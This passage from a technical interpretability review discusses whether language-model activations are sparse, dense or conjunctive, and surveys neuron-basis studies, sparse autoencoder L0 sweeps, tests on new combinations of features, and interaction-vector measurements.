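A probe trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it. The probe could have learned to detect whether the city is in the named country, which is the same as truth in statements without "not" but gives the wrong answer for every negated statement. This explanation is simpler than a strong interaction between truth and negation, though that is also possible. For these sentences, truth is itself an exclusive-or, because a statement is true when either the city is in the named country or the statement contains "not", but not both. The model has good reason to compute this exclusive-or, unlike the one of speaker and negation.

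Researchers who discussed the results proposed several reasons why a model might contain an exclusive-or that it does not need. One is that different properties share components. If the same attention head carries information about both the speaker and the word "not", the presence of one could slightly change how strongly the head carries the other. This change would be consistent, so a probe could detect it.

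Another possibility is that the probe adds up many features that each correlate with a particular combination, as basketball does with "Michael" and "Jordan". A third is that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers use them. All three would produce a real interaction in the activations, but the model computes it for later use only in the third case. The experiments did not test whether later layers use the interaction, so they are weak evidence that conjunctions account for much of the model's computation, though they are good evidence that the code is not perfectly additive.

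### Neurons with one main job

Several reports in late 2026 argue that individual neurons in language models are much cleaner than most researchers believed. These neurons are the hidden units of a model's feed-forward blocks (MLPs). Each one computes a number for each token, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the model's activation.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations, which Cammarata considers separately. Cammarata presents the figures as preliminary, since they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For instance, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but also weakly to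 other voyages and to steam engines.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on inputs that look unrelated, some about the author of the fourth Gospel and others about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but in both cases it helps the model produce "John".

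These findings count against the view that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but a neuron with one main job can still have nonlinear mixed selectivity. For example, a neuron for the Titanic might fire when a text mentions both a ship and an iceberg, but not when it mentions only one. Cammarata would count this as one main job, while Dang and colleagues' test, with "ship" and "iceberg" as the two variables, would classify it as nonlinear mixed selectivity.

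The design of these neurons makes such conjunctions easy. In the models that Cammarata and Tigges's group at Goodfire studied, a neuron's activation is a product of two parts:

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input, g and u are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. Suppose g · x is 1 when one property is present and 0 otherwise, and u · x does the same for another property. Since SiLU(0) is 0 and SiLU(1) is about 0.73, the neuron's activation is 0.73 when both properties are present and 0 in the other three cases. Its interaction is therefore 0.73, and it adds 0.73 times its output vector to the model's activation only when both properties are present.

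### Clean neurons and dense activity

Neurons that each encode a single variable are also weak evidence that a code is sparse. In the example with 60 yes-or-no variables, the code would still be dense even if each variable had its own neuron.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured density separately from mixed selectivity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss at predicting text rose by only 2.9 percent. They also found that most neurons have a single function or one that clearly dominates, though some have several.

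In each layer, 320 neurons remained, which is similar to the L0 of many SAEs. But this count excludes the neurons of another expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. inneratom-ai (2026) included that expert's neurons in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that the model needs about 12 percent of its active neurons to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent.

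The same analysis covered 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families that aren't mixture-of-experts models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

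The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on a typical token, while its activations have 5,376 dimensions. If we treat the neurons' output vectors as a dictionary, the resulting code is far denser than that of an SAE with a few hundred active latents. The count may be too high, because setting neurons to zero also removes their average activity, which a single constant vector could supply on every token. The model might need fewer neurons if we replaced weak activations with their averages instead of zeros.

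Even an accurate count of active neurons would not give the number of active features. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent related concepts. If a hundred neurons contribute to one fact, thousands of active neurons could represent far fewer features.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the parts of a model that cause particular outputs and found that these circuits can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents. This undermines the argument that SAEs are needed to find small circuits. But a circuit includes only what matters for one output, so it can be small even when the model represents hundreds of other variables on the same token.

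## Tests that could show the sparsity assumption failing

Representations that are not sparse and a badly fitted dictionary can produce the same latents, so researchers can seldom tell from a finished dictionary which is the cause. They can learn more by changing one thing at a time, either varying the SAE while keeping the network fixed or varying the text in controlled ways.

### Sweeping the L0

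If activations are sparse sums, SAEs should work best at an L0 close to the number of features active on a typical input. Reconstruction error cannot identify that L0, because a wrong dictionary can beat the true one when the L0 is too low, as the toy experiments showed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead propose the decoder projection score, which needs only the SAE's atoms and some activations. For a batch of b activations and an SAE with h latents, the steps are:

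1. Subtract the SAE's constant vector from every activation.
2. Take the dot product of each result with each atom, which gives b × h projections. All atoms have length 1.
3. Sort all the projections from largest to smallest.
4. Read off the value at position n × b.

The score is roughly the nth largest projection of a typical input onto the atoms. The researcher chooses an n above any plausible L0 but no higher than about half of h, so the atom with the nth largest projection should belong to a feature that is absent from the input. If the atoms are correct and nearly perpendicular, that projection is close to zero. For example, suppose n is 2 and an input contains only feature A, at strength 1. With correct, perpendicular atoms, the second largest projection is 0. If the atom for feature B also contains half as much of A's direction as of B's, it is 0.45. A lower score therefore suggests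 that the atoms mix fewer features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried a simpler measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of atoms. This average should rise when many atoms contain parts of the same features.

Five SAEs were trained at each L0 from 2 to 25 on toy data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, and both measures were lowest at 11. The projection score was nearly flat just above 11, so it is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is slightly too high. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to 11 kept many wrong latents, while SAEs that started at 20 and moved to 11 recovered the features. When an SAE has a bad dictionary at the right L0, the cause may therefore be the L0 it had earlier in training.

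The curves were less clear in language models. On layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B and layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the score rose sharply at low L0. The elbow, where the curve bends, was at an L0 of around 200, where sparse probing had also worked best. Llama's curve had a clear minimum, but Gemma's was shallow over a long range above the elbow, with its lowest point somewhere in that range.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted the distribution of the projections on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the projections spread widely around zero, and at 200 they formed a much narrower peak. At 750 the peak was narrower still, but a separate hump of large projections had appeared. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed, so that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. BatchTopK applies one threshold to every latent, which would make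 this hard to avoid.

A sweep that found no good L0 would be weak evidence of a dense code, because the shape of the curve depends on the SAE as well as the network. On that same layer, BatchTopK had a minimum at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every n tested, while JumpReLU had a clear minimum only when n was 16,000. The experiments also covered only linear features, so nobody knows what curve a conjunctive code would produce.

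Finding a good L0 would not prove that the code is sparse either. The five-feature toy model had a correct L0 even though each feature was present on 40 percent of inputs. A wrong dictionary can also score well on the cosine measure. The earlier dictionary of 640 atoms represents 60 yes-or-no variables in 100 dimensions by dividing them into groups of six. Atoms from the same group have an average cosine of about 0.48, but atoms from different groups are perpendicular, so the average over all pairs is only about 0.05, compared with 0.08 for random directions. The dictionary would look clean, although none of its latents fires every time a particular variable is true.

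Varying the dictionary size along with the L0 might be more informative. In the same example, reconstructing everything takes an L0 of 30 with 60 atoms, 20 with 160 atoms (in groups of three variables), and 10 with 640 atoms. The best L0 of a dense code could therefore keep falling as the dictionary grows. In a sparse code, a larger dictionary should mainly add rare features, which would raise the best L0 slightly. But merging a general feature with its specific kinds also lowers the L0 in a sparse code, so the test can't fully separate the two cases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a single dictionary size for their language models.

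### Combinations missing from training

A dictionary of true features should still work when familiar features occur in a new combination. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They generated sparse variables with values between 0 and 1 and compressed them with a random matrix, for instance from 100 variables to 47 dimensions. The first variable occurred only with variables from the first half of the list during training, and only with variables from the second half during testing. A classifier used the SAE's latents to predict whether the first variable was above 0.5.

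One test of whether the task was possible gave the true dictionary to FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code of each input separately. With 50 to 10,000 variables, it was correct about 97 percent of the time on new combinations, and its codes had an average correlation of at least 0.83 with the true variables. The correlation for SAEs was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, even on familiar combinations.

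An SAE could fail here because of its encoder or its atoms. To separate the two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's atoms and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation hardly changed, at roughly 0.15 to 0.4. When they also used FISTA to learn a new dictionary, the correlation rose to between 0.75 and 0.95 on the smaller problems. The SAEs' atoms were therefore the main problem. TopK was a partial exception. In one experiment with 100 variables, its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and its correlation on new combinations was 0.87. In another experiment with 100 variables, its correlation levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45.

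The failures with thousands of variables are weaker evidence. With 5,000 variables, atoms from both SAEs and FISTA-based learning had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions. The training set had just 5,000 samples with ten active variables each, so a typical variable was active about ten times. Researchers train SAEs for language models on hundreds of millions of tokens. Lack of data does not explain the failures with 100 variables, since most SAEs improved little when given up to 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU got worse.

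All of these data were sparse and additive, so an SAE that fails on new combinations may just have learned the wrong atoms. Linear probes can also fail on such data. With 100 variables and at least 1,000 samples, a probe on the compressed data reached 68 percent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 88 percent for the dictionary learned with FISTA. Superposition alone can make a probe fail this way. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that for a million variables with 100 active at once, a sparse search needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. An interaction between properties is therefore only one possible reason why a probe trained on one kind of text fails on another.

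A language model has no oracle dictionary, but averages over labelled texts could substitute for one for a few properties. Suppose an SAE's training text includes French statements and English questions, but no French questions. If the code is additive, the average activation for French questions equals the average for French statements plus the average for English questions, minus the average for English statements. If this prediction is accurate and the SAE still fails on French questions, the failure comes from the SAE. If the prediction is wrong, the two properties interact.

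Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. Their tests on language models used only familiar combinations. On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers averaged 95.8 percent with FISTA codes, 94.6 percent with TopK latents and 95.6 percent with the raw activations.

### When an adjective switches latents off

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect that adding "yellow" to a text about a shovel would activate more latents without deactivating any. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on the noun. They used SAEs from eight language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

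The adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the latents that were active on the noun alone. The loss grew with the number of adjectives, though the first had the largest effect, and it was usually larger in later layers.

Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on sums of known directions and checked whether the latents for two features together were the union of the latents for each alone. On three measures of overlap, where 1 is perfect, the scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. The SAEs scored this well even though the training data were fairly dense, with each feature active on 20 percent of inputs, but the test inputs contained only one or two features. A high score also doesn't prove that the dictionary is correct, because an SAE that switched on the same latents for every input would get a perfect score.

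Bolik and colleagues conclude that latents do not combine like items in a bag. They consider two ways in which the SAE could be responsible and judge both to be incomplete explanations:

- **Interference.** Atoms overlap, so adding some directions can push other latents below their thresholds. When the researchers added random atoms to the activations, this switched off a comparable share of latents in some layers. But in the Gemma models it happened mainly in early and middle layers, whereas real adjectives had more effect in later ones.
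- **Absorption.** A latent for "yellow shovel" could silence the one for "shovel". Matryoshka SAEs should then lose fewer latents, but they showed similar trends to other SAEs. This comparison is weak, because all the Matryoshka SAEs were for Gemma models and all the others were for different models.

An SAE can fail the test for reasons other than a conjunctive code. A TopK SAE cannot pass, as Bolik and colleagues acknowledge, because each new latent has to displace an old one. If k is 32 and the adjective adds eight new latents, at least 25 percent of the old ones must turn off. Counting latents as on or off also exaggerates small changes. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80 percent of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to zero on the noun before the SAE applied its threshold, and few were strongly negative.

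The adjective also changes which word comes before "shovel". That word is "a" in "This is a shovel" and "yellow" in "This is a yellow shovel". If the model represents the previous word, a latent for "the previous word is *a*" would stop firing even in a perfect dictionary. This fits the finding that the first adjective had the largest effect. A useful control would be to change the preceding word without describing the noun, for example from "a shovel" to "the shovel", and count how many latents stop firing.

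A related test measures how latents affect the model's output. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) keeps or removes the contributions of groups of latents, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the effects of single latents add up to their joint effect. This matters to anyone who edits several latents at once, but it does not show whether the code is additive, because a later neuron can stop the effects from adding even when the code is additive. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and a later neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), removing either property lowers its output from 1 to 0, and so does removing both.

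### Measuring interactions without a dictionary

The interaction vector avoids many of these problems because it does not depend on an SAE. Two studies from late 2026 measured interactions in language models with a generalisation of this vector called the functional analysis of variance. This method calculates the interaction between two variables by taking the average activation for each pair of values, then subtracting the overall average and the separate effect of each variable. For two yes-or-no properties, the result when both are present is the interaction vector divided by four.

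*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that require arithmetic with months. A prompt might say that January to March is as long as May to some other month, and the model has to answer "July". The three given months vary independently, which makes 1,728 combinations for each of ten versions of the prompt.

In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the interaction between the first two months depended mainly on the gap between them. From about layer 18, the interaction among all three months depended mainly on the answer. Subtracting the two-month interaction around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced the model's accuracy, as did subtracting the three-month interaction in later layers. When Arora and colleagues kept only the three-month interaction and the overall average in those later layers, accuracy was higher than in the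 unmodified model. The interactions between other pairs of months were just as orderly, but subtracting them made little difference.

This is much stronger evidence than the earlier probes for exclusive-or, because it shows that the model uses some of its interactions. But it doesn't rule out a sparse sum. If the model has one direction for each possible answer, those directions appear entirely in the three-month interaction, because averaging over any one of the given months makes every answer equally likely. A dictionary with 12 atoms, one per answer and only one active at a time, would describe this part of the activation perfectly, even though it depends jointly on the three given months.

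In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions in ordinary text. They compared the activations of 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for each word in each class, then divided the differences among these averages into a part for the word, a part for the class and an interaction between the two. In the last layer, the interaction accounted for 10 to 25 percent of the differences. For 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects, it accounted for 5 to 9 percent. The interactions made up only 2 to 8 percent of all the variation in the activations, which includes variation due to context.

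Houghton and colleagues' way of handling noise is useful for any such test. An interaction estimated from a limited number of texts is never exactly zero. Suppose the activations in each of four groups scatter around their average with a mean squared distance of 1, and each group has 100 texts. Even if the code is purely additive, the estimated interaction vector will have a length of about 0.2. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the texts into halves and made two estimates, w + e₁ and w + e₂, where w is the true interaction and e₁ and e₂ are independent errors. The dot product of the two estimates is on average the squared length of w, because the errors cancel.

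A real interaction can still come from the network's architecture. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language in which word and class had purely additive effects. Networks with a ReLU still had a detectable interaction in 45 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. The median share was only 0.6 percent in the widest networks, so this effect probably doesn't explain shares of 10 to 25 percent in language models, though these have many more layers in which interactions can build up. Unlisted features, such as basketball in the earlier Michael Jordan example, are a more serious worry.

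### A factorial test of conjunction latents

Neither study compares an interaction with an SAE's atoms. Adding that comparison would show whether a conjunction latent reflects the network's code or only the SAE's objective. The following test is a proposal, with published precedents only for its first half:

1. Choose two properties that can vary independently, such as language and sentence type. Write many sets of four matched texts, one for each combination.
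2. Calculate the interaction vector separately on two halves of the sets, and use the dot product of the two results to estimate its squared length. Keep these texts out of the SAE's training data.
3. In a random half of the sets, swap the labels of one property and calculate the interaction again. Repeat this many times to get a shuffled baseline.
4. Find latents that fire on texts with both properties but not on the other three kinds.
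5. Check whether each such latent's atom is a weighted sum of the two properties' directions or also contains the interaction vector.

Swapping one property's labels within a set reverses the sign of that set's interaction, so a consistent interaction averages out over many sets while the noise remains.

For the last step, let a be the average when only the first property is present minus the average when neither is, let b be the same difference for the second property, and let w be the interaction vector. As in the synthetic experiment proposed earlier, the latent's atom should be close to a + b if the latent is an artefact, and close to a + b + w if it reflects a conjunctive code, or to w alone if the latents for the separate properties stay active.

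The difference is easy to miss when the interaction is weak. If a, b and the interaction vector w are perpendicular, and a and b have length 1, then w makes up a third of the atom's squared length when its own length is 1, 11 percent when it is 0.5, and 0.5 percent when it is 0.1. The shuffled interaction vectors from step 3 would show how much overlap to expect by chance. Researchers could also remove w from the atom and check whether deleting the latent still has the same effect on the model, as Chanin and colleagues did with the S direction in the latent for "short".

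If the interaction is no larger than the baseline, a conjunction latent for those two properties is probably an artefact. If the interaction is real and the latent's atom contains it, the latent describes something the network stores. If the atom does not contain it, the SAE has combined two directions and left the interaction elsewhere, perhaps in the residual. If the interaction is real but there is no conjunction latent, the dictionary has a gap. PolySAE could help choose which pairs to test first, because its decoder learns a vector for each pair of latents and Koromilas and colleagues designed it for combinations that need their own direction.

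The direction of w matters as well as its length. If normalization scales every activation to length 1, properties at (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a combination at (0.71, 0.71) instead of (1, 1). The interaction is then (−0.29, −0.29), which lies in the same plane as the two properties and needs no new atom. An interaction outside that plane is better evidence of a conjunctive code. In the study by Houghton and colleagues, most of the interaction lay outside the space spanned by the word and class directions, with 7 to 24 percent inside it.

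This test measures additivity and gives little evidence about density. To study density, researchers would have to vary many properties and count how many have their own direction and are present together in ordinary text. That count would be a lower bound on the number of active variables, because researchers can only test properties they thought to list. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, but a standard design that tests 128 of them can estimate all 45 pairwise interactions if higher-order interactions are negligible.

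### What each test predicts

Splitting, absorption or low recovery alone cannot show whether a code is sparse, dense or conjunctive, because SAEs can produce all three symptoms from data that are sparse and additive. The table compares these symptoms with the other tests. Its column for a conjunctive code assumes that the researcher lists only the separate properties as features, since listing their combinations could make the same code additive.

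| Test | Superposed sparse code | Dense additive code | Conjunctive code | Fitting failures that could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, absorption or low recovery | Possible | Possible | Possible | Low L0, sparsity penalty, stalled training |
| L0 sweep | Low best L0, steady or rising as the dictionary grows | High best L0, falling as the dictionary grows | Unknown | One threshold for all latents, merged features |
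| Comparison with Gaussian data or random atoms | Real activations and trained atoms do better | The same, unless the variables are Gaussian | The same | Poor training can hide the advantage |
| Deleting dense directions and retraining | Few dense latents to delete | Dense latents do not return | Depends on density | One latent pooling many sparse features |
| Training from new random seeds | Mostly the same latents | Different groupings of variables | Unknown | Unfinished training, too few latents for rare features |
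| Predicting the residual from the activation | Works if features are missing | Works if dense directions are missing | Works if interaction directions are missing | Reconstructions that are too short |
| New combinations | True dictionary works | True dictionary works if the L0 is high enough | Atoms for single properties fail | Wrong atoms, too little data |
| Adding an adjective | Noun's latents stay on | They stay on if the L0 is high enough | Some may switch off | TopK limit, absorption, interference |
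| Interaction vector | Near zero | Near zero | Clearly above the shuffled baseline | None, though unlisted features can mislead |
| Atom of a conjunction latent | Sum of two directions | Sum of two directions | Contains the interaction | Noisy atoms, or an SAE that misses the interaction |
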